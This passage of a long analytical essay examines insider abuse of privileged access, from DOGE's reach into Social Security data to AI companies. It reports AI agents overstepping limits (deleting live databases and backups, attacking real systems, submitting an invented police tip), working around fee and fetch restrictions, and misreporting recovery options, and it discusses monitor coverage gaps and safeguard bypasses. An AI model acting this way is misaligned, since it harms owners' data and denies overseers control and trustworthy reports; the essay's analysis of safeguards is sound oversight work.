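Some senior officials at the Social Security Administration resisted. Tiffany Flick, then the agency's acting chief of staff, said in a declaration for a lawsuit that the Trump administration pressed the agency to hire Akash Bobba, a DOGE software engineer, and give him access to its data. This included a database of names, immigration status and other details about everyone with a Social Security number, according to Nextgov's *Lawsuit outlines how DOGE pushed for access to Social Security systems* (2025). Flick wrote that other agencies normally need an agreement to get such data, and that reaching one takes months and several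 levels of review, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

Flick and the agency's acting head, Michelle King, left in February 2025. King's replacement was Leland Dudek, a mid-level employee then on leave over allegations that he had improperly shared information with Elon Musk's team. In April, an appeals judge wrote that the agency had given DOGE more access than all but a few of its most experienced and trusted employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025).

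Two unions and an advocacy group had sued, and on March 20 Judge Ellen Hollander temporarily restricted the access. Four days later Dudek swore that the agency had revoked the DOGE team's access to systems containing personal information. In January 2026 government lawyers had to correct that statement in a filing. *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees*, by the blogger Lambert, reproduces part of it. The law professor Steve Vladeck counted six material misstatements in the government's earlier submissions, five of them from the agency's declarations.

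The same filing disclosed that DOGE employees had shared data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved. The agency couldn't determine what they had shared or whether it was still on the server, according to *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) reported that two of the employees had also secretly talked with a group that wanted to overturn election results about matching Social Security data with voter rolls. The agency said it had not yet seen evidence that the group received any data, according to AARP. The agency referred both employees to the Office of Special Counsel for possibly breaking the law against political activity at work.

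The government has nevertheless done well on appeal. The Supreme Court suspended Hollander's later, longer-lasting injunction, and on April 10, 2026, the full Fourth Circuit appeals court cancelled it. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026), the majority held that the evidence Hollander had when she issued the injunction did not show that the plaintiffs were likely to suffer irreparable harm. That evidence predated the January admissions, and the ruling left open whether the access was lawful. Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026) reports that a Fourth Circuit panel also cancelled limits on DOGE's access to personal data in a separate case brought by unions and veterans. The Social Security case continues. In June, Hollander refused to withdraw or pause an order she had made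 after the appeal ruling (*AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, 2026).

### When to obey and when to refuse

Elected leaders and their appointees answer for what agencies do, so they need to be able to direct the computer systems that carry out the agencies' work. If career administrators could choose which appointees may look at the payment systems, voters could not change who controls those systems. Gioeli noted that his bureau had no policy excluding political appointees.

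The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that more than 560,000 payments over two months, worth about $23 billion, had plainly invalid taxpayer numbers. Without valid numbers, the bureau couldn't check whether the recipients owed the government money, though the payments themselves may have been correct. A new administration could reasonably want its own people to examine such a system. But the inspector general found the problem by asking the bureau's staff to run a query, which didn't require administrator access.

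The argument for refusing some orders is that a legal limit offers little protection if the officials it binds can suspend it, or can suspend the record-keeping that would show they broke it. Hollander had to rely on the agency's own account of its compliance, and correcting the record took ten months.

These arguments are in tension with the lesson from San Francisco. A rule that administrators must always yield to a superior prevents lockouts by administrators, and it would have required Terry Childs to give up the passwords when his manager asked. But it also removes a check on superiors. If Berulis's account is right, the rule would have required NLRB staff to create unrecorded accounts with power over all of the agency's cloud systems.

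The rule could avoid part of the conflict by letting administrators refuse to give someone new access, provided that they never use the refusal to keep the owner out. An engineer who declines to create an unrecorded account leaves the agency's existing administrators in place. Childs's refusal was different because it left San Francisco without an administrator.

A new agency head may want a top-level account because they suspect the existing administrators of hiding something. Letting those administrators refuse would protect the people under suspicion, but the account would give the new head the power to erase the evidence. A third party has to decide whether to grant it, or has to keep a record that neither side can alter.

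### Three safeguards compared

The table shows what three possible safeguards might have changed in each episode.

| | Treasury | NLRB, if Berulis is right | Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with referral to an independent body | Little, because staff and DOGE had agreed on a plan | A decision on the accounts before anyone created them | A decision on Bobba's access before Flick and King left |
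| Logging that no officer can waive | A list of what Krause saw, if staff had to record viewings | Evidence of whether the accounts existed and what they did | A quick check of Dudek's sworn statement |
| Access for a stated purpose and time | Already in the plan, though the spreadsheet bypassed it | An auditor's role instead of a tenant owner's | Access to the data that a particular project needed |

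**Refusal with referral.** An administrator who refuses an order should have to refer it the same day to a body named in advance and outside the chain of command. No superior should be able to withdraw the referral. If Berulis is right, the US-CERT report lacked this protection, because someone above the head of security could cancel it.

Refusal alone is weak because leaders can replace whoever refuses, as the change of leadership at Social Security shows. The referral therefore has to freeze the request, so that a successor can't grant it before the body rules. Staff could misuse the freeze to stall a policy they merely dislike. To limit that, the rule could allow referrals only for orders that appear to break a law or court order, avoid logging, or give one person control of a whole system. The body would also need a short deadline, perhaps two working days. If it missed the deadline,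 read-only access could go ahead, but requests for unlogged or top-level access would stay frozen. An ordinary lawsuit is too slow for this. The Social Security plaintiffs sued in February 2025 and were still in the trial court 16 months later.

A leader can order staff to switch off any log that the agency runs, so a body outside the agency needs to keep copies. The agency's systems would immediately send this body a record of every new account and every change to anyone's access rights or to the logging itself. They would also send a short signal every few minutes, even when nothing had happened, so that the outside body would notice if the records stopped.

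A tenant owner could still cut the connection, but the outside body would already have the record of that account's creation and would see the signal stop within minutes. For cloud systems, the contract could require the provider to send the records directly. Berulis wrote that only Microsoft, the NLRB's provider, could stop a hostile tenant owner.

Choosing the outside body is harder for a government than for a company. The president directs the executive branch, so another executive agency might not be independent enough. GAO reports to Congress, but a president could reasonably object to letting Congress watch the executive's work as it happens. One compromise is for GAO to store encrypted records while a court holds the key and releases it only for an audit or a lawsuit. GAO could then check that records were still arriving without being able to read them.

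The rule also needs an exception for outages. If the system refused all privileged logins whenever the connection failed, a broken cable could lock out the people who had to repair it. Two administrators could use emergency "break-glass" access together and keep a written record until the connection returned.

Even a better log can't record everyone who sees data or what they do with it. Staff would have to write down themselves who was watching when they opened a system for somebody else, and who asked for a spreadsheet. Even a complete log at the Social Security Administration could show only that data had gone to an outside server, not what anyone did with it there.

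**Access for a stated purpose and time.** This is the least confrontational of the three options, and the Treasury's plan came close to it. The leader gets access only to the data the task requires, and the system removes that access automatically on a fixed date. The purpose has to be narrow enough to keep some data off limits. "Checking foreign-aid payments from January" would do that, but "understanding payment processes" could justify opening almost any file at the bureau.

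This check can fail because the person who approves the purpose usually works for the person requesting access. A leader can ask for a broader purpose or keep renewing the access, and a subordinate may not feel able to object. Sending every approval and renewal to the outside log would at least give auditors a record to question.

Agencies should first adopt logging that no one can waive, because it doesn't delay lawful orders and it protects honest leaders against false accusations. They can then give most officials a month of read-only access on the day they ask for it, and send only requests for unlogged or top-level access to the independent body. An official with a good reason for a top-level account would wait two days at most.

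## Unauthorised changes by employees and AI agents at AI companies

An inspector general can ask the NLRB who ordered any unrecorded accounts, but when somebody changes a chatbot's instructions at a private company, the public usually has to rely on what the company announces. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice announced that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. Companies have also begun to give administrator rights to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands themselves. Some of these agents have destroyed live systems in seconds.

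### One text for every conversation

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts ahead of a user's messages to direct a chatbot's answers, as TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* explains. Users typically don't see it. The same prompt goes ahead of every conversation, so a single edit changes the answers everyone gets from then on.

Developers can also change the model itself, but that takes more work than editing a system prompt, which an employee with the right access can do in a minute. In 2024 Anthropic produced a version of its model Claude whose answers kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had to find the parts of the model that represented the bridge and then amplify them.

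The right to edit a live prompt is therefore a powerful kind of privileged access. Misusing it isn't seizure in the strict sense, because the company still controls its access rules and can reverse the edit. The harm comes from what the chatbot tells people before the edit is reversed.

### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed a new instruction in Grok's public system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought it would help, and that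 Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when somebody edited the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. One user who asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got an account of the claim and of an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, which quotes Wired. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) opens with a similar case, in which a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

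The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. Late on Thursday, xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies. It acknowledged that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

According to xAI, reviewers missed a bad change in February, and in May someone changed the live prompt without going through them. Whatever xAI changed after February, it was still possible to bypass review. More careful reviewers might have caught the February change, but only a system that blocks unapproved prompts would have stopped the one in May.

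Users caught the February edit because they could read the prompt, and the May edit because the answers were absurd. An edit that slightly shifted Grok's answers on one subject, in a prompt nobody could read, might have lasted much longer.

xAI did not name whoever made the May change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was more forthcoming in October 2024, when it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It said that the interference had not affected its commercial products.

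Outsiders also can't tell whether anyone ordered the May edit. Platformer noted that Musk often posts similar claims about South Africa. This is weak evidence of an order, since an employee might have acted on a superior's instructions, tried to please Musk unasked, or shared his opinion. xAI's log might not settle the question either, because a log records which account made a change, not any conversation beforehand. Grok produced a purported text of the edit for the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, but Platformer rightly warned against trusting a chatbot on this.

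### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to handle problems with Grok's answers. Outsiders can easily check only the first promise.

Within two months, xAI's published prompts proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a system prompt that included a line about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found no trace of this line in the history of the published prompts. People who relied on them would not have known about the line, whether or not anyone at xAI had approved it. Willison judged xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt went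 live.

The July replies show that xAI's new arrangements didn't prevent another incident. They don't prove that the company broke its promise about monitoring, because the team's job was to respond to incidents. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI reversed prompt changes after racist replies, so the company could still undo its edits quickly.

xAI did keep publishing. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment from that November, found that the company regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products. It found no such transparency from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their leading systems. Anthropic published some of its prompts, though without the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party index page, still listed xAI's collection about a year after its creation.

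A public collection of prompts contains what xAI chose to post, and outsiders can't confirm that it matches the live prompt without a record from the machine that runs Grok or a reliable way to extract the prompt from the chatbot. They also can't see whether an employee can still bypass review, or how many people monitor Grok's answers overnight.

### Agents with an engineer's rights

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for its customers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was 
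conducting a 12-day experiment with the agent when it deleted his production database, which held live records. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change.

The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and announced in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the restoration had worked. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. If an owner had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

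Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separating the databases was the most important change, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however it interprets an instruction to stop.

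Amazon had a similar incident in December 2025 with Kiro, its coding agent. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro change a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was down for 13 hours.

Amazon disputed the report. It said the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

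These accounts are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was working with its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. The engineers made an error in granting access, and the agent then used that access destructively. Blaming only the error in granting access would be like calling Snowden's copying the NSA's user error. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that an engineer could previously get such access without it. The two-person rule for Kiro was ineffective because the agent could act with the permissions of an engineer who was not bound by such a rule.

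It isn't clear how often this has happened at Amazon. Employees told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In March, Fortune (2026) described an internal document that had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". That reference was deleted before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

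The most destructive of these cases happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the live database and its attached backups with one command to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reported that it had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

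The agent had found a token (a digital key that programs use instead of a password) that gave it unrestricted access to the company's Railway account. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation or check whether the token was meant for test or live data. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the missing data from off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Muneeb Akhter's deletions at Opexus took nearly an hour, so his former employer could in theory have interrupted him.

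In these three cases the agents destroyed systems without changing anyone's permissions. An agent that rewrote the rules it worked under would be closer to the case of Ruth and her table. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, had described an agent that rewrote a company's security policy after the company gave it the text. Kurtz sells protection against such behaviour and did not name the company, so his story is a reason to test for it but poor evidence of how common it is.

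### Claude on other people's websites

In a post about its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic described an internal log of misbehaviour by AI agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another copied an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that October, gave a broader account. During tests and internal use, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. It had also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests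 after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the form was a police department's tip line and that Claude had invented the tip.

These cases differ from the deletions at PocketOS and Amazon because nobody had made Claude an administrator of the websites. Anthropic's controls on what Claude could reach from inside the company were too loose. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It told the affected government agencies and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked reliably.

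Rijo noted that the report did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic had reviewed or the frequency of the behaviour. The report therefore has the same gap as the collections of human insider cases, although a company that keeps its agents' transcripts could count both the incidents and the runs without any.

### Error and intent

Terry Childs's trial depended partly on what he knew. Knowledge and intent are harder to establish for an AI agent, but some incidents look more deliberate than others. Deleting code after misreading an instruction looks like an ordinary mistake. The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify because the agent used a key that nobody had given it for that task, though there is no sign that it was trying to harm the company. Working around a fee or an access check is closer to deliberate misconduct because the agent encountered a restriction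 and found another way to get the same result.

An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a fluent confession without an accurate record of its reasons. This applies to the agent at PocketOS, which Crane wrote had "confessed in writing". Replit's agent similarly gave Lemkin a confident but wrong answer about recovery.

Developers can run the same situation again with one fact changed, which no court could do with Childs. Anthropic tried this after more serious incidents in its cybersecurity tests, where it asks models to attack practice systems. Its researchers edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked them anyway, though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. That counts against the most innocent explanation, that the model mistook a real system for a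 practice one.

In the same assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide evidence. Schulte and Sharp, by contrast, both deleted logs or arranged for their deletion. This account of the models' behaviour comes from the company that makes them.

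A confirmation step may be enough to stop an agent that has made a mistake, but an agent that treats restrictions as obstacles may look for another route. The organisation therefore has to test its controls against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

### Which controls carry over from people

Of the safeguards used with human administrators, narrow access rights carry over best to AI agents. An agent should have its own account, with access only to the systems its task requires, instead of borrowing an engineer's. The company can then also tell from the log which changes the agent made. But the PocketOS case shows that limiting the account isn't enough if the agent can read a file containing a more powerful key, and an agent can search thousands of files for such a key in the time a person takes to open one. Rhyne's employer also left powerful credentials in a file when it kept administrator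 passwords in a spreadsheet.

Requiring a second approval also works for AI agents if the system receiving the command enforces it. Railway could have required a person to confirm the deletion of a live database through a separate login, so that the agent's token alone would not have been enough. The approval has to come before the deletion starts, because nobody can step in during a deletion that takes nine seconds.

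People who are asked for approval too often are unlikely to read each request closely. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission requests, though most of those requests may have been harmless. Organisations should reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a live database or changing access rules, and let software screen the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that software screening led to fewer harmful actions than manual prompts.

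Backups need to be kept where neither an AI agent nor a rogue administrator can reach them. PocketOS lost the backups stored with its database but recovered because Railway had others elsewhere. The owner should also test recovery personally, since Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether it was possible.

Close supervision is easier with AI agents than with people. Few engineers would accept a monitor that read every command before it ran and could stop their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, that monitors models in roughly this way during the company's tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

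ByteDance could dismiss its intern and California could imprison Childs, but an AI agent has no job, savings or liberty to lose. PocketOS could stop using Cursor, but this would not change how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved for anyone else. Only the model's developer can retrain it, and the developer must first learn of the incident.

The law can still apply to the people who build agents and set their permissions, though those people may disagree about who was at fault. Masad accepted responsibility on Replit's behalf, Amazon blamed its engineers' configuration, and Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Childs went to prison for a California offence that requires a person to have acted knowingly. An engineer who carelessly gave an agent too much access would probably not be guilty of that offence, even if the agent locked the owner out as completely as Childs did.

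## Judging what frontier AI developers have promised

xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's instructions, and in May 2025 somebody went around it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish many rules of this kind, covering who may copy a model, who approves its release and how the company watches its own staff. Outsiders can seldom inspect the systems behind these rules, but they can compare the rules with the ways other organisations lost control. Five questions cover most of the ground:

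1. Who can change the access rules? Anyone who can edit them can take any right the system recognises, as Ruth did in the small firm.
2. Who can change the logs? Nickolas Sharp hid his theft from Ubiquiti by shortening the time it kept its records.
3. Can one person shut out the rest? Terry Childs and Daniel Rhyne both could.
4. Does the rule bind executives? Daniel Berulis swore that NLRB staff had instructions not to record powerful new accounts.
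5. Has an outsider tested it? The NSA declared repairs complete that outside auditors then found unfinished.

Many documents don't address one or more of these questions. An omission is a reason to ask the developer but isn't evidence of failure, because the developer may lack the control or may have it and not have published it.

### Which insiders the promise covers

Most published security promises concern model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, since anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual yardstick. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5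 their top-priority operations.

Developers still use this scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 once models can automate AI research. Anthropic has stopped listing the controls that each future level of capability would require, because it found that approach too rigid. It now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. This is harder for outsiders to check than a list of controls, because they have to judge the argument and usually need inside information to do so.

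Anthropic uses the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, which it activated in May 2025, for its current models. ASL-3 excludes many of the insiders whom RAND's level 3 includes, so the matching number is misleading. The standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 14, 2025, when Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this change in its log of policy updates as a minor revision to a footnote.

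In its May 2025 report on the standard, Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. An administrator of those systems therefore counts as sophisticated from the first day in the job, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the standard would stop that person. The same would apply to Childs, Snowden and Schulte in equivalent jobs.

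Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. It was mainly worried that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards and use it to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it worried more about AI systems sabotaging the company's work than about stolen weights.

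This may be right about which event is more likely, but it is less reassuring about the consequences. According to prosecutors, a single insider gave the CIA's hacking tools to WikiLeaks. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but if an employee published a model's weights, everyone would have access to an unguarded copy that Anthropic couldn't recall.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a plainer reason for the exclusion: defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers needed "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The exclusion was still there in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the higher bar. The 2026 explanation is more useful to an outsider than the 2025 one because it admits a gap in the defences instead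 of arguing that the gap hardly matters.

It is also unclear who counts as an insider when the weights are on another company's computers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word naturally means people who work at Anthropic, not employees of Amazon or Google. On that reading, the exclusion doesn't cover the cloud companies' staff, and Anthropic's standard has to protect the weights from them. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access. Only an audit of the partners would show whether they comply.

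### Two-party control and the ways around it

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The one most relevant to the earlier cases is two-party control, Anthropic's version of the two-person rule. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

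Requiring a second person to approve requests for model weights should stop somebody who has stolen one employee's login. It is less effective against an employee with a plausible reason to ask, because the second person may approve out of habit. Anthropic's February report suggests its own staff did this with commands from its coding tool. Requests for weights are presumably much rarer than those commands, so each one should be easier to take seriously.

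Exceptions to two-person rules could matter more than careless approval. Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed one such rule by using an engineer's permissions. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so it evidently had some. It hasn't published how many people can access the model weights without a second approval. In the February report it redacted part of its note on two-party control. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls it listed and didn't say which six.

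A second control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. With a cap of ten megabytes a second, the copy would take more than two days, which gives the security staff time to notice. The cap protects the weights only if the thief can't raise it or leave with the weights on a disk.

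Both controls depend on who can change their settings. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code that runs its security systems, and makes particular teams responsible for the most critical parts. If these protections cover the settings for two-party control, a single engineer can't quietly switch it off. In its description, Anthropic doesn't say whether they do, or who may grant an exception in an emergency. The company's own model, Claude, already helps review routine changes.

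### What the records missed

Anthropic collects its security logs centrally and uses software to check them for unusual activity. Its August 2026 report, as ai.rud.is describes it, shows how much this monitoring can still miss.

From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors hired through outside vendors to rate the model's answers used it without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody had a list of suspicious exchanges to review. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Nothing suggests that anyone chose this setting to hide something, but it would have suited an administrator who wanted to remove the safeguard and conceal its absence.

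In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the deletion. It thinks the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

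Even where monitoring was on, coverage varied widely. One monitor covered a quarter of the consequential actions from common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model used tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate all happened in the second group. Outsiders also gave the first warning in April 2026, when a few contractors used a stolen key to reach models they had no permission to use. Nobody took any model weights. Anthropic cut the contractors off within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the route had been open for weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

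The company reported all this itself, and a developer that published less might look safer without being safer. On August 31, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most internal use of agents. In the October 19 version of its safety roadmap, it set a non-binding goal of having comprehensive central records of its critical development work by January 1, 2027, with AI checking them for worrying behaviour by people and other AI systems. The goal leaves open who could delete the records or exempt people from them. In February, a small minority of employees had opted out of one monitoring system, some because they handled users' private data.

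### Executives and outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy goes furthest on the fourth question, but as a recommendation to the whole industry. It recommends that once models can automate AI research, developers restrict staff "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as their most privileged engineers, so that none of them can get around the rules on using the models. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, but that it would meet them if it had a clear lead over its competitors. If its competitors all had strong protections, it would try to match those protections.

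The policy's commitments leave much of the authority with the chief executive. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether the protections are adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, but the board has to approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors. The CEO therefore can't rewrite the policy alone, but the policy doesn't address whether the CEO could order an administrator to waive two-party control temporarily.

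Outsiders have tested some of the controls. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. Outside auditors have also reviewed the design of Anthropic's security controls, and the company hires specialists to attack them.

Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its redactions would prevent a reader from judging the risk. The Trust can request one at any other time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and said he would ask for one next time. A yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether they worked.

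The table gives Anthropic's published answers to the five questions.

| Question | Policy, July 2026 | Published controls and reports, May 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the access rules? | Silent | Some changes need extra review; silent on who grants exceptions |
| Who can change the logs? | Plans central records; silent on who can alter them | Central logging; silent on who can alter it |
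| Can one person shut out the rest? | Silent | Silent |
| Does the rule bind executives? | Recommended for the industry, not promised | Two-party control covers "any employee"; silent on waivers |
| Has an outsider tested it? | Review required in some cases | Yes for monitoring; outsiders also test weight security, but the results are not public |

Anthropic probably left the third question unaddressed because it wrote its standard for weights to stop theft, and a thief doesn't need to lock anyone out. But an administrator who shut out colleagues could control how a model runs or what it learns without copying anything, and two-party control over the weights might not prevent that.

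### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI is rewriting its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*. In the April 2025 version, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. It is therefore fairly clear that only the board can bind executives. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework required safeguards during development for any model that reached its highest risk level, "Critical", but didn't specify what those safeguards were.

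OpenAI soon needed the part missing from its 2025 framework. In August 2026 it said that its forthcoming system Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It was rewriting the framework as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal obligations and has sections on security, who is responsible for managing risk, and how the company changes the framework. It is a better starting point for the first three questions, since answers from the 2025 document may not last.

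METR reported in October 2026 that it had tested OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and found gaps. OpenAI responded that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

Google DeepMind ties its promises to RAND's scale. Its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends about level 2 for several dangerous capabilities and about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The scale covers malicious insiders only from level 3, so level 2 offers little assurance about administrators. A level also describes the attacker the company wants to stop without specifying the arrangements for doing so, such as who edits the access rules.

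xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 claims enough security to keep a motivated attacker who isn't working for a state from stealing critical information about its models. Taken literally, this covers a disgruntled engineer, which would make it a stronger claim than Anthropic's. It is more likely that xAI was thinking of outside criminals. An outsider would need to see the controls before giving the company credit for the broader reading.

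### Why developers keep the details private

Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal reasons and to protect trade secrets, public safety and people's privacy. Public safety is the strongest of these reasons here, because a list of unmonitored systems would help an attacker. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld the simplest ways to disable its monitoring partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A model trained on descriptions of the gaps might be better at exploiting them.

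Secrecy does less to stop insiders, though, because many of them are allowed to read the private version. Anthropic shares the complete risk report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to share the full report with all staff who had regular clearance. It narrowed the group partly because the company was growing. The reduction makes sense, but an administrator of the monitoring system would know the system's weak points anyway. The public can't tell how serious a redacted caveat is.

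An outside reviewer can resolve some of this. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their view of whether the redactions were justified. A reader could then learn that two-party control has a serious exception without learning how to use it.

### What governments ask for

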